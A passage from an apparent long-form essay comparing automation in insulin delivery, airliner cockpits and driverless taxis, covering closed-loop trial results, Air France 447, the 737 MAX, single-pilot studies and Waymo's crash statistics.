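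Despite good trial results, many people stopped using the 670G's automatic mode. Lakshman and colleagues cite a study in which a third of users had stopped within 12 months. Of those, 62% blamed the sensor, including times when the system left automatic mode without warning. Later hybrid systems stay in automatic mode far more of the time. Boughton, in *Real-world evidence on the CamAPS FX hybrid closed-loop system*, analysed data from 35,714 users in 2024 and found that the median user spent 95.7% of the time in automatic mode and 69.6% of the time with glucose in range. Median time in range was 76.1% for users aged 65 and over and 62.5% for those aged 18 to 22.

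Missed meal doses probably explain some of that difference, because young people are more likely to forget them and counting the carbohydrate in a meal is laborious at any age. Several systems therefore require less than a full count. Users of the iLet, made by Beta Bionics, enter only whether a meal is larger or smaller than usual. MiniMed, formerly Medtronic's diabetes business, sells a small pump with an algorithm that detects and responds to rapid rises in glucose, according to MiniMed (2026).

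### Dropping the meal announcement

Users had systems that could dose for meals unaided before companies did. In 2013 people with type 1 diabetes and their families, impatient with slow commercial development, began writing their own algorithms and connecting them to ordinary pumps and sensors. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of these open-source algorithms, OpenAPS, came to handle unannounced meals. When glucose rises unexpectedly, it gives a series of small extra doses and cuts the background insulin that would have followed. The total dose may be much the same, but more of it acts early. Some users found that, with careful tuning, they no longer had to announce meals.

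Other algorithms try to recognise the meal itself. The simplest look for glucose rising faster than some threshold over successive readings, and others use neural networks, sometimes with heart rate or wrist movement as additional inputs. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that detect unannounced meals or compensate for them. In the median study, the algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were real meals. At three meals a day, that means a missed meal about every three days and a false alarm about every five.

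An 88% success rate falls short of one nine (90%) and would be far too low for a self-driving car. It is tolerable here because a system that misses a meal still adds insulin as glucose rises. Slow detection does more harm than missed meals. Detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes, and in one study cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, a system that took 40 minutes kept glucose in range for less of the day than a hybrid system did. Much of the evidence in the review also comes from simulated patients, so the trials on people matter more.

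The first of these trials on an open-source system, Pancreas4ALL, was published in 2023. In it, 16 adolescents at a residential camp spent three days each with exact carbohydrate counts, rough meal announcements and no announcements, in random order. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in all three periods, and nobody had glucose below 54 mg/dL during the days without announcements. A trial that small, at a camp, could not have revealed a modest difference between the periods, but it showed that the approach was feasible three years before CamAPS Liberty launched.

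The randomised trial CLOSE IT, reported in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026), is a much better test. It enrolled adults aged 18 to 70 with type 1 diabetes, who all used an open-source system with meal announcements for 12 weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 73 of them to stop announcing meals (36) or carry on (37) for another 12 weeks. In the last two weeks, those who had stopped spent 66% of the time in range, against 69% for those who carried on. After adjustment for each person's starting point, the difference was −2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to 1.7).

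The best estimate is a loss of about 30 minutes a day, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 90 minutes to a gain of 25. The result met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority, which means the researchers could rule out a loss larger than a limit they had set. Lal and colleagues note that the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, so the result may not apply to them. Excluding them probably made the test harder, since smaller meals are easier for these systems.

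The CLEAR trial studied the people whom hybrids serve worst. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* (Kadiyala, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, in which 24 adolescents aged 13 to 19 with poor glucose control used CamAPS HX, a fully closed loop from the University of Cambridge, for eight weeks and their usual pump with a sensor for another eight, in random order. Time in range was 45% with the automatic system and 32% without it, a gain of about three hours a day, but they were still out of range for more than half the day. Because the comparison pump had no automation, CLEAR does not show how these adolescents would have done on a hybrid.

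Interviews with 12 of the participants explain the modest figure. They liked not having to count or dose, and one called the system "a manageable cure". But three complained that it reacted too slowly to high glucose, and one said that highs lasted most of the afternoon rather than an hour. Hillis (2026) overstates the benefits in *CamAPS Liberty*, an article for Breakthrough T1D, by writing that all the participants slept better. Kadiyala and colleagues found that most of those they interviewed noticed no change in their sleep.

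People who manage their diabetes well have more to lose from leaving meals to the algorithm. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reviews a first trial of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm, in which 24 adults spent three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none, and three weeks announcing meals when they felt like it. Their time in range was 82.3%, 73.8% and 76.7%, respectively. Announcing nothing therefore lost them about two hours in range a day, roughly four times the loss in CLOSE IT. The algorithms differ, but so do the participants. Those in the Vivera trial were already in range about 83% of the time on Medtronic's existing hybrid system, so their own mealtime doses were helping a great deal. Even without announcements, Vivera kept them in range for longer than the average CLOSE IT participant managed with announcements. How good an algorithm must be to match a user's own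 mealtime dosing depends on how well that user doses.

CamAPS Liberty brought this to market. CamDiab, the company behind the Cambridge algorithm, announced European approval (a CE mark) on 8 January 2026, and described it as a world first in *Approval granted for the world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026). It launched in March. Liberty is a mode within the company's existing hybrid app, which users can switch on for a day or leave on permanently. According to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*, it uses a more proactive version of the hybrid algorithm, and sales in each country depend on local approval. Hillis wrote in June that it would "soon" be available in the UK app. She adds that nobody has studied it in pregnancy or in children under 13, so the recommended operating domain excludes both groups.

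### Type 2 diabetes

Full automation looks easier in type 2 diabetes. Many people who take insulin for it still make some of their own, and their bodies often respond poorly to insulin, so a dosing error moves their glucose less. Their meals vary as much as anyone's, but that variety creates fewer kinds of dangerous situations. Medtronic (2025) reports that in a 90-day study of 236 people with type 2 diabetes, a hybrid system raised time in range from 76.4% to 84.9%, with glucose below 70 mg/dL for only 0.3% of the time. The median CamAPS FX user with type 1 diabetes was below that level for 2.5% of the time, though the systems differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the gap in risk. Bellini reports that in a 13-week trial of another hybrid system, twiist, 307 adults with type 2 diabetes went from 57% to 73% time in range, with no cases of severe hypoglycaemia.

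Insulin dosing leaves enough margin for error to try full automation on frail patients. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis, average age 68, used a Cambridge fully closed loop for 20 days and their usual insulin for another 20, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the closed loop and 37.7% with usual insulin, and low glucose was also less common with the closed loop. One person had severe low glucose during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running.

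MedTech Dive reports that Insulet, which makes tubeless pumps, tested a fully closed loop on 24 people with type 2 diabetes, who spent 24% more time in range than on injections. The company plans a pivotal trial in 2026 and an application to the FDA in 2027. Under its definition, a "fully closed-loop" system also frees doctors from choosing the initial settings and adjusting them later.

### What users still do

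Lal and colleagues rank levels of automation by what the user can stop doing. At the level where a system handles meals, the user still manages exercise, other changes in insulin sensitivity and equipment failure. At the next level, the user manages only equipment failure. At the top level, the user sets the system every few days and can otherwise forget it. Liberty's removal of meal announcements puts it at the first of these levels, two below the top.

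Exercise is hard to manage because working muscles take up glucose and make insulin more effective, often for hours afterwards. If someone goes for a run two hours after lunch, the lunchtime insulin is still active, and stopping the pump can't remove it. Current systems let the user set a higher glucose target in advance. Participants in CLEAR had a similar function, Ease-off, which they used mainly before physical activity. They also had Boost, which temporarily raised the dosing, and used it two or three times a week, typically after something sugary. Illness, stress and hormonal changes also alter how much insulin a person needs, and the system detects them only through their effect on glucose. Lal and colleagues point out that users who no longer announce meals find it harder to remember to report these changes, which happen less often than meals.

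Equipment failures are rarer and can be more dangerous. If the tube under the skin kinks or comes out, the pump may keep running while no insulin reaches the body. As glucose rises, the algorithm increases the dose through the same tube. Pump users lack the reserve of long-acting insulin that people on daily injections have, and Ramchandani and Heptulla warn that ketoacidosis can follow within seven or eight hours. A sensor that fails in the middle of a meal leaves the algorithm without data when they matter most, and a flat phone battery can break the connection to the pump. A sensor that also measures ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis, might help, but researchers have not yet validated it for this purpose.

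The user is therefore the fallback, much like the driver of a Level 3 car, but usually has hours to respond rather than seconds. The extra time makes a human fallback more practical here than on a motorway, provided an alarm goes off and the user hears it. When Liberty launched, Close Concerns, a company that reports on the diabetes industry, was still asking what fallbacks Liberty has if something fails.

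For a long time, users will still have to fill the pump, change the tube and sensor every few days, and learn to recognise a failed infusion site. Dosing for meals may become optional. HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026) notes that some people may still want to do it when they don't need to, and the Vivera results suggest a reason for careful users to do so.

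### Grading systems by outcome

In October 2026 Brynn Marks of Breakthrough T1D and colleagues published a new roadmap that drops the stages (summarised in Isaacs 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*). A fully closed-loop system may use any combination of algorithms, sensors, hormones and drugs, but it must not require users to announce meals or activity. The roadmap then grades systems by their users' glucose levels, mainly by time in tight range, the share of the day between 70 and 140 mg/dL. Systems in every class must also keep time below 54 mg/dL under 1%.

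| Class | Time in tight range | Exercise test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 50% | No |
| 2 | More than 70% | No |
| 1 | More than 90% | No |
| 1a | More than 90% | Yes |

Class 3 corresponds to roughly 70% in the ordinary, wider range. By that conversion, the CLOSE IT averages would fall just short both with and without meal announcements. Vivera without announcements would pass among its 24 well-controlled users, while CamAPS HX would fall far short among the adolescents in CLEAR. The roadmap also requires trials to enrol representative groups and to show less distress and a better quality of life among people who were struggling. Isaacs explains that this guards against a developer testing only highly engaged people on low-carbohydrate diets.

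Only Class 1a systems have to pass an exercise test, in which the user's glucose must not fall below 54 mg/dL during 30 minutes of moderate exercise. HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) describes the test as "somewhat aspirational". It is also easier than much real exercise, because the user starts with glucose in the tight range and has eaten no carbohydrate for two hours, so little mealtime insulin is still active. The test doesn't cover a run straight after lunch, when the pump can do the least to stop glucose falling. A system could therefore reach the top class and still leave its user to manage many kinds of exercise.

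### Slow insulin and variety

Nine and a half years passed between the 670G's approval and Liberty's launch. The remaining failures happen several times a day, when glucose rises too high after ordinary meals that the user hasn't announced. If variety had been the main obstacle, the failures would have clustered in rare, odd situations. Meals differ in size, timing and composition, but the system registers each as a rise in a single number and responds with some amount of insulin. It doesn't have to work out what a meal means, as a car must with a road worker's stop sign, so g in the failure formula is low for an unfamiliar meal.

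Drugs that mimic amylin, a hormone that slows the emptying of the stomach, make glucose arrive later, which gives insulin more time to work. Lal and colleagues report that, in trials, adding such a drug allowed simple meal announcements to do about as well as full carbohydrate counting, even though the drug gives the algorithm no information about what the meal contains. Medtronic (2026) says that faster insulins may also help its pump "catch up" after a late or missed dose, though the company sells the pump and so has reason to be optimistic.

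Variety still played some part. Sensor noise or stress can also make glucose appear to rise, so an algorithm that doses at the first sign of a rise will sometimes be wrong. Insulin acts for too long for the algorithm to dose immediately and correct its mistakes later, so it has to wait until it is more certain, which reduces time in range. Users also vary. Lal and colleagues note that OpenAPS has more adjustable settings than any other system, and that few specialists know how to tune them, while commercial systems tend towards one design for everyone. A system that handles unannounced meals is harder to build for thousands of people who never change a setting than for enthusiasts.

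Most of the nine and a half years can reasonably be attributed to slow insulin, and a smaller share to differences between users and ambiguous readings. This division is rough, partly because companies keep many of their algorithms secret. About three of the years came after Pancreas4ALL had shown that the approach could work, and some of that time went on longer trials and approval. Rare situations account for little of the nine and a half years, since users still largely had to handle exercise, illness and failed infusion sites themselves when Liberty went on sale.

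Failures caused by a slow actuator (the part of a control system that acts on the world, here the pump and its insulin) can therefore be mistaken for a long tail of rare situations. They can also look like a cap on autonomy, because more data would not lower the failure rate much, though a faster insulin would. Exercise is a more likely source of a true long tail in diabetes, because it varies in kind, intensity and timing, and the glucose reading doesn't show that a run is about to start. Even during exercise, slow insulin causes much of the harm, since a pump whose insulin wore off in minutes could stop dosing when the run began.

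## Airliners: from the autopilot to the two-pilot cockpit

An airliner responds to its controls within seconds, much faster than blood sugar responds to insulin. Autopilots have done most of the steering for decades, yet every large passenger aircraft still flies with at least two pilots. One reason is that an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, whereas an insulin pump can stop dosing for an hour without disaster. Many twin-engine airliners fly ocean routes where the nearest suitable airport may be three hours away on one engine. Whatever takes over in an emergency must fly the aircraft, choose an airport and land, and on airliners only pilots can do all of that.

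### From five people to two

Lawrence Sperry, son of the American inventor Elmer Sperry, demonstrated an automatic stabiliser near Paris in June 1914. He flew past the judges with his hands in the air while his mechanic walked out along a wing. A spinning gyroscope keeps its orientation when the aircraft tilts, and Sperry's device measured the tilt against the gyroscope and moved the control surfaces to level the wings. It took over the constant small corrections that pilots had to make to keep early aircraft upright. Later autopilots also held a heading and a height, and followed radio beacons.

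Airliners began landing automatically in the 1960s, in large part because of British fog. In June 1965, a British European Airways Trident flying from Paris to Heathrow made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. Radio beams from the runway marked the line and slope of the descent, and a radio altimeter measured height so that the autopilot could raise the nose at the right moment. No pilot could safely take over a few metres above the ground in fog, so the Trident had three parallel control channels, and two could outvote a third that disagreed. British regulators wanted no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, or seven nines of reliability. Engineers could aim that high because the system operated only in the last few minutes of flight, at runways with the right transmitters and in limited winds.

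Flight management computers became standard on new airliners in the 1980s, beginning with aircraft such as the Boeing 767. Pilots enter the route before departure. The computer then tracks the aircraft's position, works out economical speeds and altitudes, and sends commands to the autopilot and the automatic throttle.

Meanwhile the crew shrank. A long-distance airliner of the 1940s might have had five people in the cockpit.

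| Crew member | What made the job unnecessary | Roughly when |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Clear voice radio that pilots could use themselves | 1940s and 1950s |
| Navigator | Doppler and inertial equipment that calculated position | 1960s and 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Computers that monitored the engines and other systems | 1980s |
| Second pilot | Nothing yet | |

The flight engineer's job disappeared after a long dispute. American pilots' unions wanted a third crew member on the new jets, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly them safely.

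Engineers could specify the tasks of radio operators, navigators and flight engineers. The second pilot's job is harder to specify because it includes checking everything the first pilot does and taking over if necessary. Regulators also consider the number of passengers. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) explain in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* that one pilot may fly some small aircraft partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

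### The parts of a flight that nobody planned

Flying a route is easy to automate because people have already removed most of the variety. The waypoints and runways are in a database, and controllers keep other aircraft out of the way. The autopilot has to follow a line through mostly empty air, where very little needs interpreting.

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) has the best figures on everything else. The working group, which included US regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers, used records from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary airline flights around the world. Pilots had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of the flights and with adverse weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally planned and entered it in the computer.

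The 20% figure is sound, but it counts "threats", meaning anything that makes a flight more complicated and could reduce its safety margin. Many of the malfunctions must have been minor faults that a checklist dealt with, and the weather figure doesn't separate light icing from a thunderstorm. The data show how often pilots had something to handle, but nobody knows how many of those flights would have ended badly without them. Even so, the figure sets a demanding standard for software. If software dealt correctly with 99.9% of flights that had a malfunction, one in 5,000 of all flights would still go wrong, or about 20 a day if airlines operate very roughly 100,000 daily flights.

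Much of the other unplanned work involves people. Rosenkrans (2014), in *Automation Vulnerabilities*, gives the example of a controller who suddenly changes an aircraft's cleared path, forcing the pilots to reprogram the computer or steer by hand at a busy moment. When a passenger falls ill, the pilots may have to consult a doctor by radio, decide whether to land early, and find an airport with suitable weather.

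Some malfunctions have no checklist. The working group cites the Qantas A380 whose engine burst in 2010 and the US Airways A320 that lost both engines to a flock of birds in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. Airlines and manufacturers told the group that such failures may be becoming more common. Cockpit systems now share sensors and computers, so one bad input can cause a cascade of misleading indications, and manufacturers cannot test every combination.

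### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the forward-facing probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic throttle then disconnected, as their designers intended, and the flight-control computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.)

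The captain had just left for a scheduled rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break, but the crew never made the recovery manoeuvre of pushing the nose down and keeping it there. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't recognise the stall either. By then the measured speed was so low that the computers treated the sensor readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing everyone on board.

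The original fault was rare, but ice had blocked the speed probes on similar Airbuses before, and those crews had landed safely. The manufacturer's procedure was essentially to hold a known nose angle and power setting until the readings came back, which on this flight happened within about a minute. France's accident investigation bureau found in its 2012 final report that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in that procedure or in manual flying. The automation had detected its own problem and handed over control, so the weak point was the fallback, which is h in the failure formula.

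### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed because software acted on false data without detecting the error. The software, called MCAS, moved the tailplane to push the nose down if the wing's angle to the air became too steep. Each aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 that sensor, a replacement, was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, the crew brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had assumed crews would recognise the movement within seconds as a runaway tailplane,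 a fault with a known procedure, but the pilots were dealing with several other false warnings at the same time.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the night before. A third pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit. The crew switched off the motor that moved the tailplane and landed safely.

A faulty sensor is one of the most ordinary aircraft failures, and Boeing's fix was simple. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once each time it is triggered, and cannot overpower the pilots. The crashes are therefore poor evidence that rare situations limit autonomy, and better evidence for Koopman's point about the road worker's stop sign, that a fallback is useless if the machine detects no error.

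### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are poor backups for good machines. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

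Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either. Skills fade without use, so a pilot who rarely flies by hand will do it less well when it is needed, which is likely to be in abnormal conditions. People also learn how a system behaves by controlling it. The first supervisors of an automated system had often done the job by hand, but their successors will not have had that chance. Psychologists had known since the 1940s that even a motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom requires intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

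The working group's evidence from airlines largely fits. Its 26 accidents don't include Air France 447, but investigators blamed manual handling errors in more than 60% of them and found the pilots "out of the control loop" in more than half. In seven of them, pilots selected the wrong autopilot mode. Records of normal flights contain a more direct clue. Pilots rarely fly a go-around, in which they abandon a landing and climb away, and 98% of the go-arounds that followed an unstable approach exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Go-arounds are hard even for pilots who practise them, so lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. Almost every organisation the group interviewed worried that manual skills were declining, but few could prove it, because airlines don't usually collect the data.

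Automation has still made flying safer overall, despite the loss of skill. A US safety programme reported that the fatality rate in commercial aviation fell by 83% in the decade to 2007, and the working group attributes part of that fall to automated systems. But as the autopilot improves, pilots may lose skill and become less effective as a fallback, so h can't be treated as a constant. Drivers who supervise their cars face the same problem with much less training.

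### The European study of one-pilot flight

Manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest, and this arrangement could reduce the crew to two. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether it would be as safe as having two pilots awake in the cockpit. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), by Rutten, Zon and Roelen of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), presents the results.

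The researchers listed the situations airline crews face, from a radio call to a fire, and asked how each would change with one pilot in the cockpit. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots, and two experiments in realistic simulators. One experiment, in an A320 simulator, tested fatigue, boredom and waking from sleep. The other, in an A350 simulator, tested how a lone pilot handled normal flight and malfunctions. One pilot was in charge for up to 150 minutes.

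The first hazard was pilot incapacitation. A second pilot notices closing eyes, sweating or odd control inputs, and in a 1971 simulation the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect a subtle case. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Software could check for missing or illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long stretches of a cruise. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and cargo flights often have no attendants.

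Sudden medical collapse is rare, at less than one case per million flight hours. Pilots in the survey reported noticing milder impairment in a colleague far more often, about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define impairment, and many of the cases were probably fatigue. Fatigue still matters here, because in the A320 experiment 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

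The resting pilot is slow to take over, because sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one, but the test was small. It was also fairly gentle, because the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. A loss of cabin pressure would be much worse, because at 35,000 feet people typically stay alert enough to act for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask.

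The study also examined the loss of cross-checking, in which each pilot checks what the other does. During a simulated medical emergency, one lone pilot chose an unsuitable airport, and the mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot returned. Software might check predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found nothing that could check all decisions. The pilot flying alone also couldn't leave the cockpit to use the toilet.

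The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that cruising with one pilot is as safe as cruising with two. They did not show that one-pilot cruise is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems they were developing, so the study could not judge how well those systems would work. EASA adds that the conclusion is based on the current cockpit.

### Variety or a missing second person

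Some hazards in the study can arise on an ordinary flight, because a lone pilot who collapses, dozes off or needs the toilet has no second pilot there to take over. Sleep inertia in the resting pilot matters only when the lone pilot needs help quickly, usually because something unusual has happened. Cross-checking is hard to automate because the decisions are so varied. Most of the difficulty with one-pilot cruise therefore comes from the limits of a single person, and variety makes some of it worse.

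The variety of rare situations explains why an airliner needs a pilot at all more than why it needs two, since the second is there because a pilot may fail. If software could handle malfunctions, diversions and sick passengers, a pilot's collapse would hardly matter. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck argue that an aircraft with only one pilot on board would need to be able to fly itself, including take-off and landing, and that the pilot would be there to make decisions in unforeseen events.

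Aviation medicine has a rule of thumb that shows how much the second one contributes. Under the "1% rule", an airline pilot may fly with up to a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year, which is about one in a million per hour. The usual derivation assumes that only a tenth of each flight is critical, and that the other pilot would fail to save the aircraft in one critical case in a hundred:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ crashes per flight hour

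With one pilot and no backup, every incapacitation would cause a crash, and the rate would be 10⁻⁶, a thousand times as high. To make up the difference, an automatic system would have to save 999 of every 1,000 such flights. The rule's assumptions are rough, but the gap is so large that they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. US records from the 1980s, cited by Rutten and colleagues, also support it. The other pilot landed safely after all 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, while 32 incapacitations in charter flying, all on flights with a single pilot, led to 32 deaths.

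### Manufacturers and unions

Airbus presented one-pilot cruise in 2022 as "an ambition for long haul flights". Its design aims included managing drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload, helping the pilot with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. The project consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, among others, according to *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025). EASA decided the project should stay away from public conferences because the subject was sensitive.

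Unions oppose the idea altogether. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper for the United Nations' civil aviation agency in August 2025, the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) argue that automation should help two pilots, not replace one. They say the motive is to save labour costs, and that junior pilots learn by working beside experienced ones for the whole flight. ITF has since joined the Safety Starts with 2 campaign, as described in its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

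The unions have jobs to protect and the manufacturers have aircraft to sell, but the unions' factual claims about incapacitation, fatigue and cross-checking closely match the NLR study. Their argument that a lone pilot could never be safe enough goes beyond the study's findings. The cost argument is also less clear than either side suggests, because Rutten and colleagues expect little economic benefit unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours.

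For now the unions have what they wanted. EASA's next step is to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness, and to test it on flights with two pilots. Dubois reports in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Airbus's advanced automation project, Dragonfly, may stay at the research stage for years.

### Emergency landing in light aircraft

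Some small aircraft already have a system that can land them without a pilot. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button to start the system, or it can activate itself. It then selects an airport, communicates with air traffic control and lands (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). Garmin, the American company that makes the system, first received approval for it in 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had it (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

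Garmin Autoland has had one recorded use in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). In December 2025, a King Air turboprop lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system took over, flew to an airport near Denver, announced its planned landing by radio and landed. Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and their company said they had deliberately left the system in control.

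This is the closest thing aviation has to a safe stop. It works because it only has to land the plane safely, not reach the destination. Controllers can clear other traffic out of the way, any suitable runway will do, and the system doesn't have to diagnose a fault or weigh a passenger's illness against the weather. It also has an easy standard to beat, because on a light aircraft with one pilot, the alternative is often a passenger who has never landed a plane. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) describes a passenger who safely landed a King Air in 2024 after the pilot's cardiac arrest, but such landings only sometimes succeed and can't be relied on.

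An airliner would need far stronger evidence, because the system would be replacing a trained second pilot. One success in one attempt is almost no evidence that the system would work 999 times in 1,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 landings without a failure. Simulators and test flights could supply many of those landings, but they would not include every combination of a sick pilot, a damaged aircraft and bad weather.

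Regulators can also take permission away. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew permission for single pilots to fly some Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with its conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later the head of the FAA supported looking for another route to approval (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). In this case, the number of pilots depended on how well people followed the rules as well as on what the aircraft could do.

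EASA's plan to test new functions on two-pilot flights could supply some of the missing evidence without the flights having to rely on those functions. Suppose 100 airliners each fly 4,000 hours a year with software that monitors the pilots' alertness. At the rate reported in the survey, pilots would notice about 800 cases of impairment in their colleagues each year, enough to compare the software with a human observer. A pilot would suddenly collapse less than once every two years, so the airlines would learn much sooner whether the software can detect drowsiness than whether it can detect a collapse.

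## Driverless taxis: restricted areas and remote helpers

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. It is a Level 4 vehicle on SAE's scale, which means it needs no human driver as a fallback within the conditions it is designed for. Cars lost their drivers before airliners lost their second pilots partly because a car can nearly always stop. The largest operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google, whose cars rely on remote assistants.

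### From 98% of the steering to an empty seat

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States, mostly on motorways, in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the 2,850 miles. That was short of two nines (99%), even though the van only had to steer. A computer used a camera's view of the road to keep the van in its lane, while the two researchers worked the accelerator and brake throughout and steered the other 50 miles or so.

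In 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered a prize for a vehicle that could cross part of the Mojave Desert with nobody aboard. The best entry covered about 7 of the 142 miles. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In 2007 the agency held the contest on the streets of a closed air base, where the vehicles had to give way to each other and to cars with human drivers. Six vehicles finished.

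Google hired several engineers from those races and started its self-driving project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The first public rides with nobody at the wheel came 25 years after the 98% drive.

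Growth has been much faster since then. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. In February 2026 it gave more than 400,000 a week. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo doesn't publish its exact fleet size, but Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, listed in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars.

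Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If its cars were equally busy elsewhere, the national total was roughly 600,000 a week.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had over those miles with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

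| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | About 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The table counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police crash records and annual mileage figures for the counties where the cars run, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense neighbourhoods have more crashes. For the "any injury" row, they also adjust for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

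The percentage reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This difference in human rates is the main reason the reduction is 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles.

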